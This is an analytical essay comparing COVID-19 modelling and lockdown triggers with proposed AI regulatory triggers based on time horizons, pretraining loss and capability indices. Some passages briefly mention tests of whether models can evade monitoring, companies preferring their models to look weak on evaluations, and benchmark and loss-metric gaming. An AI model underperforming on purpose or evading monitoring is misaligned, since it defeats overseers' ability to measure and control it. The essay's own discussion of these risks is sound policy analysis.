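Several groups can also agree because they share a mistaken assumption. Nobody on SAGE seems to have strongly challenged the idea that the government could impose restrictions only once. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces the Inquiry's finding that SAGE recruited through existing networks and professional connections, with no systematic process to ensure broad expertise. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, has since accepted that the scientists were wrong to think they could fine-tune restrictions to produce a manageable wave over the summer, as the BBC reported.

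### The Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on political decisions, known as Module 2, in November 2025. It concluded that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have begun a week earlier, and that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. According to *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

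The Inquiry calculated its figure of 23,000 by subtracting the deaths in a conditional projection by Ferguson's group from the actual deaths. The projection estimated a 48% reduction in deaths. Humpherson (2026), writing for the statistics regulator in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, criticised the Inquiry's executive summary for stating that modelling had "established" the reduction, since the estimate depended on uncertain assumptions.

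Humpherson also found that the summary misdescribed the scenario. Ferguson confirmed to him that the modellers had moved forward by a week both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures that the government announced on 16 March. The figure of 23,000 is therefore the estimate for a scenario in which the government asked people to stay apart on 9 March and ordered them to stay at home on 16 March. Moving only the lockdown would presumably have saved fewer lives.

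The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, conceded that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, he explained that Hallett had relied on all the evidence, including a consensus among witnesses, and had used the model as an illustration. By his account, the model was not what persuaded her. The model's figure still dominated the coverage, and it came from a team whose advice the Inquiry was examining.

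Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further, accusing the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled history, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. A writer for UnHerd (2025) complained that it had ignored peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduce deaths. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who had advised the British and Scottish governments, also called the estimate contentious in an essay on allAfrica, although he accepts that earlier action would have been better. His main complaint is that advisers too readily dismissed mass testing, protection for the people around vulnerable patients, and local restrictions, leaving ministers with little to consider except lockdown.

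### The White House, March to May 2020

Projections of high American death tolls also reached the White House well before Report 9. In *Kudlow's Claim About COVID-19 Spread*, FactCheck.org describes two memos by Peter Navarro, President Trump's trade adviser. In the first, written in late January, he warned that more than half a million Americans could die. In the second, dated 23 February, he raised the possible toll to between one and two million. The White House did not issue national distancing guidelines until 16 March.

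On 31 March officials presented a projection of 100,000 to 240,000 American deaths even if the guidelines stayed in place (Madhani, Freking and Alonso-Zaldivar, 2020, *Trump warns Americans to brace*). The officials used it to explain why Trump had just extended the guidelines by a month. Aizenman, in *5 Key Facts the White House Isn't Saying about Their COVID-19 Projections*, identified five assumptions behind the figures that the officials had not mentioned, so a viewer could easily have mistaken a conditional projection for a forecast.

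According to a newspaper report quoted by emptywheel (2020), Trump was alarmed by these numbers but also impatient to reopen the economy, and he wanted data to justify reopening. IHME's falling projections suited that purpose. They dropped to about 60,000 deaths on 8 April, and on 20 April Trump said the country was heading for 50,000 or 60,000. The recorded toll passed 60,000 before the end of the month. By then, IHME's early uncertainty intervals had already proved much too narrow.

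Kevin Hassett, a former chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers with no background in infectious disease, meanwhile led a small team that built its own analysis. On 5 May the council published a chart of daily deaths with several IHME curves and a "cubic fit", which fell to about zero by 15 May. A cubic is a curve of the form

y = a + bt + ct² + dt³

where *t* is time and a computer chooses the other four numbers to match the data as closely as possible. It can smooth a noisy series well. Beyond the last data point, though, the t³ term increasingly dominates and the curve must eventually soar or plunge. Which way it goes depends on small features of the existing data.

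Mediaite's *FLASHBACK* (2020) reproduces a post in which the council defended the curve as a way to visualise irregular data. Business Insider's *White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett created a baffling 'cubic model'* (2020) reported that Hassett acknowledged using a basic Excel function. But White House officials had been relying on the cubic model and IHME's to decide about reopening, according to a news report quoted by Daily Kos. IHME's new hybrid model, by contrast, was roughly right about deaths on 15 May, which it put at 1,551, as The National Memo pointed out.

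In the same week, the press obtained a government document that projected about 3,000 deaths a day by June. In a statement reproduced by Balloon Juice, the White House replied that the document was not its own and that the coronavirus task force had not analysed the data. An official added that the document would not change the plans for reopening. Deaths in early June were nearer 1,000 a day, so the document was also wrong. The White House could not have known that in May, and its stated reasons were about who had produced and vetted the document.

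American officials did not base policy on any single model during these months. They used a frightening projection when they were extending restrictions and reassuring ones when they wanted to lift them.

### England's second lockdown

In late September 2020 SAGE put a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", at the top of its list of measures to consider. The government chose local restrictions instead. On 31 October Boris Johnson announced a second national lockdown, and Vallance showed a slide on which one curve passed 4,000 deaths a day in England.

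The UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020) labelled the curves as scenarios, "not predictions or forecasts", that assumed no change in policy or behaviour. The curves came from preliminary work in the week of 9 October, so they were about three weeks old. Public Health England and the University of Cambridge produced the highest. Reaction's *What's all the fuss about?* gives the peaks in the other three models as 2,700, 2,000 and 1,900 a day, and SAGE's own reasonable worst case for the winter as 800.

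Anyone could have checked the highest curve against actual deaths on the day it was presented. It implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the end of October, but the actual average was about a quarter of that, as the BBC reported in *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown*. If deaths were doubling every two weeks, the curve was about a month ahead of the epidemic. The modellers had newer work available, and the same slides included projections of hospital admissions from 28 October.

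The statistics regulator responded within days. In *Ed Humpherson to Sir Patrick Vallance*, Humpherson drew Vallance's attention to a public statement on transparency. Osborne (2020), in *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of ‘reasonable worst-case scenario’*, reports that the regulator criticised the government for not releasing the data and assumptions behind the 4,000 figure, and that Vallance expressed "regret" if the handling of the data had caused concern.

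The slide probably made the lockdown easier to announce, but ministers had better reasons to act than its curve. SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19*, dated 21 October 2020, put the reproduction number at 1.2 to 1.4 and warned that infections, hospital admissions and deaths in England were already exceeding the worst-case planning scenario. The modellers expected deaths to keep rising for some time even if strong measures began at once.

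### Groupthink or conditional advice?

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner see such episodes as part of a general failure. They blame poor data, wrong assumptions and groupthink, which can lead modellers to fit their results to the prevailing view. They add that extreme forecasts are more likely to be published and to attract attention. The 4,000 figure is a good example, since people remember it even though it came from the least accurate of the four models featured at the press conference.

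Defenders reply that the modellers had clearly marked their work as conditional. Two days into the first lockdown, they wrote in SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) that nobody could meaningfully forecast the epidemic yet. In September the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, drew criticism for saying that there could be 200 deaths a day by mid-November. England and Wales reached about that level in the last week of October. Simon Clarke of the University of Reading defended the basic warning in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered* (2020), but he thought that the outdated projections had only confused matters.

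Despite further restrictions, Britain's daily deaths peaked at an average of about 1,250 in January 2021, above SAGE's worst case of 800. A more transmissible variant had spread by then, so the higher peak does not vindicate the October scenarios, but it counts against critics who treated 800 as the realistic limit.

Groupthink sometimes favoured optimism over alarm. The clearest example in the British record is SAGE's agreement in early March 2020 on milder measures, and American officials favoured models that were too optimistic. Critics can also choose convenient assumptions. That same month, Ioannidis calculated that about 10,000 Americans would die if 1% of the population caught the virus and 0.3% of those infected died. Opponents of lockdowns widely cited this figure, which was also a conditional projection.

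### The reception of AI 2027

No body like SPI-M-O turns AI forecasters' estimates into an agreed statement for ministers. American officials seem to come across forecasts much as the public does. Rodriguez said in introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo that more than a million people, including Vice President JD Vance, read *AI 2027* in its first weeks. Mowshowitz also noted in *AI #117* that Vance had read it, and praised Vance's thinking about AI. When asked in May 2025 whether the United States might have to pause, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

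*AI 2027* had little visible effect on policy in its first year. Vance had already told a Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the administration continued to oppose most state regulation. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, thinks the scenario did influence Washington, but in the wrong direction. His article *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* argues that it encouraged officials to build national policy around the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Officials may have accepted the scenario's early dates as a reason to race China without accepting its warnings about losing control of AI.

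David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, declared in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking each other, so no single AI was pulling away through rapid self-improvement (Lichtenberg 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*). He added that AI systems still needed people to prompt them and check their work. These observations were accurate, but they could not refute a forecast of rapid self-improvement in 2027. By January 2026 Sacks was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune 2026), a concern that has no bearing on whether a pessimistic forecast is accurate.

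In late 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030. Marcus reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser, was angry at having been misled. The forecast had changed less than it seemed. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year, not their median, and that several newspapers compared that year with a new median.

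| Median date for AGI | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 |

The authors are partly to blame, since they put the year 2027 in the title and, by their own account, did not report their medians very prominently. Even so, an official who discarded the forecast because its date had moved was judging it by its timing. Comparing its intermediate predictions with events is a better test. When the authors did this in mid-2026, they found that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in the scenario, although they were evaluating their own forecast.

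By the spring of 2026 the White House was considering government review of new AI models before release, an idea similar to the Biden order that Trump had revoked. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the reversal to Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to exploit software flaws worried national security officials. Seeing that ability demonstrated apparently persuaded officials who had dismissed forecasts of similar dangers for a year.

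### Funders and employers

Both the forecasters and the officials who judge them have interests in the result. These are the main ties:

| Forecaster | Who pays for or employs it | Relation to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial College team | Mainly a university and public research funders | Ferguson sat on SAGE and its modelling group |
| IHME | University of Washington, with large grants from the Gates Foundation | Outside government |
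| Council of Economic Advisers | The White House | Worked for the president it advised |
| Public Health England and Cambridge | A government agency and a university | Supplied scenarios to SPI-M-O |
| AI Futures Project | Donations and grants | Outside government, and campaigns for regulation |
| Anthropic | Investors and customers | Subject to the rules that its estimates could trigger |

In Britain the same people sometimes advised the government and controlled research money. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he directed a research unit funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research. Whitty, who co-chaired SAGE, had headed that institute, according to the Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 21 November 2023* (2023). There is no evidence that this overlap changed Imperial's results, and the unwelcome advice in Report 9 is some evidence that it did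 not.

The AI Futures Project received $80,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*. The fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. Marcus calls scenarios like *AI 2027* practically marketing for such companies, because investors pay more if they think AGI is close. Vance suspects that companies asking for regulation want to crush their competitors. Sacks also had interests as a technology investor, although his firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he joined the White House.

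Anthropic has a more direct conflict of interest than any of the epidemic modellers had. A developer whose forecast serves as a regulatory trigger may have to delay its next model if the forecast is too high, whereas Imperial did not have to stop its own work if it projected too many deaths.

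## Acting on measurements or on projections

Officials who can choose among forecasts can pick the one that suits them. A trigger based on measurements leaves less room for this, because anyone can check whether a published count has passed a published threshold. Many of the explicit triggers that governments and their advisers drew up in 2020 depended on counts of patients or infections, though some of the people who set the thresholds used simulations to work out how early they had to act.

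### Four measured triggers from 2020

#### Intensive care cases in Report 9

In Report 9, Ferguson and colleagues simulated a rule that closed schools and imposed general social distancing whenever Britain's weekly count of new COVID-19 cases in intensive care reached a set number, and lifted both measures when the count fell to a lower number. In the main example, the measures began at 100 cases and ended at 50. The team also tried starting levels from 60 to 400. Report 9's range of 8,700 to 39,000 deaths comes from varying that starting level, and the lowest level gave the fewest deaths.

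Ferguson and colleagues argued that a hospital-based rule is more robust to uncertainty than measures of a fixed length. If the virus spreads faster than the modellers assumed, intensive care cases reach 100 sooner, so the measures begin sooner without anyone having to correct the model.

The rule assumed that people would comply every time. Gabriel Leung, a modeller at the University of Hong Kong, doubted this in March 2020, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Mathematics of Life and Death* (2020). Cases were rising in Hong Kong and Singapore after two months of distancing, and he attributed at least part of the rise to "response fatigue". The British government never adopted a numerical on-off rule and decided on each lockdown separately.

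#### Hospital admissions in Austin

Austin, Texas, adopted a trigger based on daily hospital admissions. In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) simulated the city's epidemic many times to find the level of admissions at which a stay-at-home order would keep hospitals within capacity with the shortest possible lockdowns.

The trigger has to be far below the hospitals' limit. Suppose a city's hospitals can cope with 200 admissions a day, infections double every five days, and people reach hospital ten days after infection. When a lockdown begins, the people infected in the previous ten days have not yet been admitted, so daily admissions will roughly quadruple before they fall. The city must act at about 50 admissions a day. If its modellers wrongly believed infections doubled every ten days, they would set the trigger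 at 100, and admissions would peak at twice what the hospitals could handle.

From May 2020 Austin used a five-stage alert system based on the seven-day average of new hospital admissions. The city moved to stage 4 in June, when the average passed 20 a day, and by that winter the highest stage began at 50. In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems* (2021), Yang, Sürer and colleagues used simulations to compare this system with others. They found that France's intensive care thresholds and a widely used American reopening indicator either required overly strict measures or triggered measures too late. Austin's mayor and its health authority co-wrote the paper, so this was not an outside evaluation.

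Austin kept the system and updated its levels, but it did not always have the power to act on them. After the city reached the highest stage in December 2020, local officials restricted late-night indoor dining over the New Year holiday, and the Texas Supreme Court blocked the order.

#### Germany's 50 cases per 100,000

On 6 May 2020 Chancellor Angela Merkel and the heads of Germany's 16 states agreed that a district would bring back restrictions if it had more than 50 new infections per 100,000 people in seven days. They based the number on what local health offices could handle, not on an epidemic forecast. The offices were supposed to have five contact tracers for every 20,000 residents, so at the threshold each team of five would receive ten new cases a week.

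The rule suited isolated outbreaks. In June the district of Gütersloh went back into lockdown after an outbreak at a meat-processing plant. By late October most of the country was above 50, and Merkel and the states agreed on national restrictions instead.

German politicians repeatedly changed the infection rate that triggered restrictions. In November 2020 parliament wrote thresholds of 35 and 50 new infections per 100,000 people in a week into law. In March 2021 the states agreed to tighten restrictions at 100, but some reached that level and didn't. So in April parliament passed a law that imposed restrictions automatically in any district above 100 for three days running. Later that year, after vaccination had weakened the link between infections and severe illness, hospital admissions became the main measure.

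#### New York City's 3% rule

Mayor Bill de Blasio announced in July 2020 that New York City's schools would close if 3% of coronavirus tests across the city came back positive, averaged over seven days. The state's limit for opening schools was 5%, and he presented the lower figure to parents and teachers as a sign of caution.

The city's rate of positive tests reached 3% on 18 November. The next day it closed its schools, where only about 0.2% of tests were positive, but left restaurants and gyms open. The state put the city's rate at about 2.5%, so even the measurement was open to dispute. Eleven days later, with the citywide rate higher than when the schools closed, de Blasio dropped the 3% rule and said that primary schools would reopen in December with weekly testing.

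De Blasio had done exactly what he promised, but the citywide share of positive tests depended partly on who got tested and revealed little about whether children were catching the virus at school, which was what mattered for the decision. Austin's trigger lasted longer, probably because the city was trying to protect its hospitals and counted the people who arrived at them.

### The cost of waiting

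A trigger based on measurements responds to what has already happened. If infections double every three days and deaths follow infections by 21 days, infections double seven times before the first deaths appear, a 128-fold increase. The table uses rough delays to show how much infections grow while officials wait for different signs.

| Sign | Delay after infection | Growth if infections double every 3 days | Growth if they double every 5 days |
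|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 7 days | 5 times | 2.6 times |
| Hospital admissions | 10 days | 10 times | 4 times |
| Deaths | 21 days | 128 times | 18 times |

A seven-day average adds about three days to each delay, because it describes the middle of the week rather than the end. Infections can double again in that time. But averaging helps officials avoid closing a city because of one bad day's data.

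For AI, much of the delay comes from legislation. During an 18-month wait like the SAFE AI Act's, time horizons that double every 3.6 months would grow 32-fold, from 27 hours to about 860 hours, or five working months. With the older doubling time of seven months, they would grow only sixfold, to about 160 hours. Unlike the three weeks between COVID-19 infection and death, this delay can be shortened if legislators pass the law and staff the regulator before the trigger is met.

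Growth in infections translates into harm more directly than growth in the length of tasks an AI model can complete. Each COVID-19 infection carried a broadly similar risk of death, so 128 times as many infections meant about 128 times as many deaths, or more once hospitals filled up. But a model that can complete tasks 32 times as long does not do 32 times as much harm. If criminals need help with a task that takes an hour, a model that can handle tasks of a few hours can already provide it, and the ability to handle longer tasks adds little. If an attack requires 200 hours of connected work, the harm could stay near zero for years and then rise abruptly. Harm also depends on how many people can use the model, what defenders do with the same technology, and whether attackers need something a model cannot supply, such as laboratory materials.

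Difficulty for AI systems does not rise in proportion to task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the systems as those that take 30, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

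### Demonstrated ability or predicted ability

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments base safety and security measures mainly on abilities AI models have demonstrated, instead of waiting until the models are widely used. A model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy access to it. Government evaluators would therefore have to test models before release. For jobs and wages, Sarma and colleagues think governments can mostly respond to observed effects if they set up retraining programmes and benefit systems in advance.

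However, they do not want these responses to be automatic, and warn against treating indicators as "trip wires". Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts dispute their significance once models cross them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

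That history supports automatic triggers at least as much as it counts against them. No government had promised to act when AI passed those milestones, so none had to. The German states in March 2021 are a closer test of discretion, since they had agreed on a threshold and some still did not act on it. New York's experience better supports Sarma and colleagues, because an automatic rule there produced a decision that the mayor reversed within two weeks.

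Abaluck objects to if-then commitments because it may be too late to prepare once an AI model has shown a dangerous ability. The same objection applies to the advice of Sarma and colleagues, who partly accept it. They want security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building evaluation capacity too early is a much smaller mistake than being unprepared.

#### A fast case and a slow case

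Suppose that models become dangerous at a horizon of 200 hours, the best model today has a horizon of 27 hours, and safeguards take nine months to install. In the fast case the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in the slow case it doubles every 12 months.

| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Models reach 200 hours | Month 10 | Month 35 |
| Work starts when a test shows 200 hours | Safeguards 9 months late | Safeguards 9 months late |
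| Work starts on a forecast that assumes the fast rate | On time | 24 months early |
| Work starts on a forecast that assumes the slow rate | 24 months late | On time |

Waiting for a demonstration makes the safeguards nine months late in both the slow and the fast case. By the time they are ready, models have horizons of about 340 hours in the slow case and more than 1,100 hours in the fast one. Abaluck's objection is therefore strong if progress is fast. Acting on a forecast does better only if the forecasters know which case they are in, and a wrong guess mistimes the safeguards by two years in either direction.

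Forecasters would revise their estimates as results came in. After four months, the horizon would have roughly doubled in the fast case and grown by a quarter in the slow one. Measurement errors of a factor of two could hide that difference for several more months.

Safeguards introduced two years early also have drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues list some of them: compliance costs that favour large companies over start-ups, barriers to open-source development, and research that nobody pursues. These drawbacks are hard to measure, so officials may give them too little weight.

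A regulator could instead keep the measured trigger and lower it to about 35 hours. Safeguards would then be ready on time in the fast case and 21 months early in the slow one, much as if the regulator had acted on the fast forecast. This is a reasonable compromise if early safeguards impose little burden, but it does not address Abaluck's other worry, about dangerous abilities that nobody is testing for.

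### What a limit on AI could measure

The compute thresholds already in law are becoming a worse guide to what models can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that set performance records. Such models fall below the threshold in California's SB 53. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to argue publicly about what to measure instead.

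#### Pretraining loss

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks such as coding problems, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts after the first stage, using text that the developers kept out of its training:

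loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next)

A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 90% would have a loss of 0.11. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, so it contains the same information.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He proposed that companies commit not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they met a concrete, measurable milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

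*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that loss has remained useful as a measure of progress while many tests became obsolete. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold does not capture.

Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results and found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of text.

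The main objection is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his company's own loss curve in reply and argued that a limit based on loss has serious drawbacks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capabilities index |
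|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. When Epoch AI launched the original index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If the same conversion holds for Anthropic's version, the two models differed about twentyfold in time horizon, despite having almost the same loss.

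A loss limit could also have had little effect for years while OpenAI's models became far more capable. Mowshowitz points out that the company's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If OpenAI had agreed in 2023 not to go significantly below GPT-4's loss, the agreement would have affected little except GPT-4.5 until 2026.

Where to set the limit is just as uncertain. Austin's modellers could calculate how many intensive care patients would follow from a given number of admissions, but nobody has a comparable way to work out which abilities will appear at a given loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI danger whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki himself lists the detachment of loss from practical tests as a challenge, and notes that the lowest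 possible loss is unknown. Loss cannot fall to zero because text is never fully predictable, and nobody can tell how close today's models are to the minimum.

Companies could also manipulate the figure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but assigns zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, so it complies with any limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might disagree about whether a new training objective or a different way of dividing text into pieces was cheating.

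Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once it was relaxed, much as infections could rebound after a lockdown. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance. They would like it more if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms. They also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through reinforcement learning alone.

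Kaplan worries that a loss limit would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be harder to align. According to Faisal, he prefers to combine a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working at the companies would check the results. This would cover more of the danger than loss does, but Anthropic's own dispute over whether AI has doubled its pace shows how hard the research measure is to apply.

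#### A capabilities index

An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index measures the finished model, so it counts gains from reinforcement learning but comes too late to prevent training. A regulator could use it to block release or internal use, but by then someone could steal the model.

An average can also hide the ability that matters. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. A model built to design proteins could therefore stay far below a limit set on the general index. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for some fields, including one for cybersecurity that uses tests outside the general index. A law could set limits on those scores instead, but each new danger would need its own score and enough good tests to support it.

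Developers can also train their models for the tests. Epoch AI runs many evaluations itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which limits how much a company can gain by reporting only its best results, but it cannot fully correct for models tuned to popular tests. Sarma and colleagues describe a related episode in which the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard differed substantially from the one it released. Once a score can delay a product, companies may instead prefer their models to look weak.

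The choice between loss and a capability index would also have changed the conclusion about 2026. OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster than before, but capability scores have not accelerated as much, as Radar Digital notes. A rule that applied when progress became three times faster could be in force if it were based on loss but not if it were based on capability scores.

#### Time horizons

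Time horizons are easier to understand than an index, but they are less exact than they look. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

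If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals more than four months of growth. A legislator could reduce that problem by tying the trigger to how fast horizons grow, which is the more reliable measurement. But fast growth is not dangerous in itself if models are still weak, so most rules would also need a threshold for the length of the horizon.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the tests greatly overstate what models can do at work. At an 80% success rate, horizons inferred from capability scores were 33 times as long as those observed in OpenAI's published data on its internal AI use, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If Naam is right, a rule meant to address the automation of ordinary research could take effect years too early.

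His comparison matters less for computer hacking. An attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in worked, much as a computer can check a coding task, so test results may carry over better. Regulators would need different triggers for these two dangers even if they used the same unit.

### When the tests run out

Kinniment and colleagues reported in a November 2026 update that METR now finds AI abilities harder to measure. One reason is that the best models succeed at nearly everything in the older tests. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was about 12 hours, but Cotra notes that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the estimate doubles every 3.6 months, that interval spans about 13 months of progress. If a law had set its limit at 20 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was over it.

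Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Timing three people on a 200-hour task means paying for 600 hours of skilled work, and some of them may fail. Cotra observes that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long a person would need for them. By the time a larger set is ready, models may be too capable for it to measure. Sarma and colleagues find that leading tests often stop distinguishing between models within two years of release.

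Another difficulty with tasks that require judgement is that people have to grade them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America. That is clear progress, but a legislator could not write it into a statute as a number. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

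These limits matter most when a company has to show that a model is safe. A model that fails a test easier than the dangerous task probably lacks the dangerous ability, provided that it was trying. Companies' safety policies rely on such failures to set an upper limit on a model's risk, which partly justifies releasing it. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that there will soon be few tests left for models to fail. It raises the possibility of using unsolved research problems instead. Solving one would show an impressive ability, but failing to solve a problem that has defeated every human expert would be no evidence of safety.

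Officials could count hospital admissions however bad the epidemic became, but the available tests may be unable to place an AI model above or below a capability threshold. A capability trigger needs a rule for that case. Treating the model as below the threshold could let the most capable models escape regulation, while treating it as above could subject a company to restrictions because evaluators lacked an adequate test.

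## Combining and scoring rival forecasts

A regulator who cannot settle a question by testing has to rely on forecasts, and needs a way to tell good ones from bad. Officials had no such method for COVID-19 in March 2020. Within two years, American researchers had collected millions of epidemic forecasts, scored them against what happened, and combined rival models into one forecast that was more reliable than nearly all of them. They could do this because every state reported a new death count every week.

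### How the Forecast Hub worked

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Universities, companies, government agencies and private individuals could submit forecasts without revealing their code. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules that made the results comparable.

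Every team forecast the same quantities, such as the number of COVID-19 deaths a state would report in a given week. The Hub announced in advance that it would check death forecasts against the counts kept by Johns Hopkins University. It also fixed a weekly calendar, so rival teams had roughly the same information. For example, a "one week ahead" forecast submitted between Tuesday 6 October and Monday 12 October 2020 had to cover the week ending Saturday 17 October.

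To enter the combined forecast, a team had to supply a range as well as a best guess. For each death forecast, it gave 23 *quantiles*, which are values the outcome has a given chance of not exceeding. A 5% quantile of 200 deaths, for example, meant the team saw a 5% chance of 200 or fewer. Case forecasts needed only seven quantiles because teams could submit them for more than 3,000 counties.

The Hub time-stamped each submission and kept it in a public archive, which held more than 92 million predictions by May 2022. No team could quietly replace a bad forecast, and anyone could compare a projection that an official cited with the others from the same week.

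Each week the Hub's staff combined the submissions into an ensemble. At first they averaged the teams' values at each quantile. From late July 2020 they took the median instead, so that one extreme forecast would have little effect on the result. They also ran a simple baseline, which predicted that deaths would stay at last week's level, with a range based on past changes. A model that cannot beat this baseline adds little to last week's count.

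### The weighted interval score

A good score has to reward forecasters both for being close and for being honest about their uncertainty. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the one the Hub used, the *weighted interval score*, in which lower is better. It starts from a score for a single interval, running from l to u, that the forecaster expects to contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α:

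interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. A wide interval therefore adds to the score whatever happens. A miss adds more if the forecaster was more confident, since α is 0.5 for a 50% interval but only 0.1 for a 90% interval. The full score combines K intervals with the error of the median, m:

weighted interval score = [½ × |y − m| + sum of (α/2 × interval score) over the K intervals] ÷ (K + ½)

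Suppose two teams both expect about 50 deaths but give different ranges:

| | Cautious team | Confident team |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 50 | 50 |
| 50% interval | 40–60 | 48–52 |
| 90% interval | 20–90 | 45–55 |
| Score if 50 people die | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Score if 30 people die | 11.4 | 17.8 |

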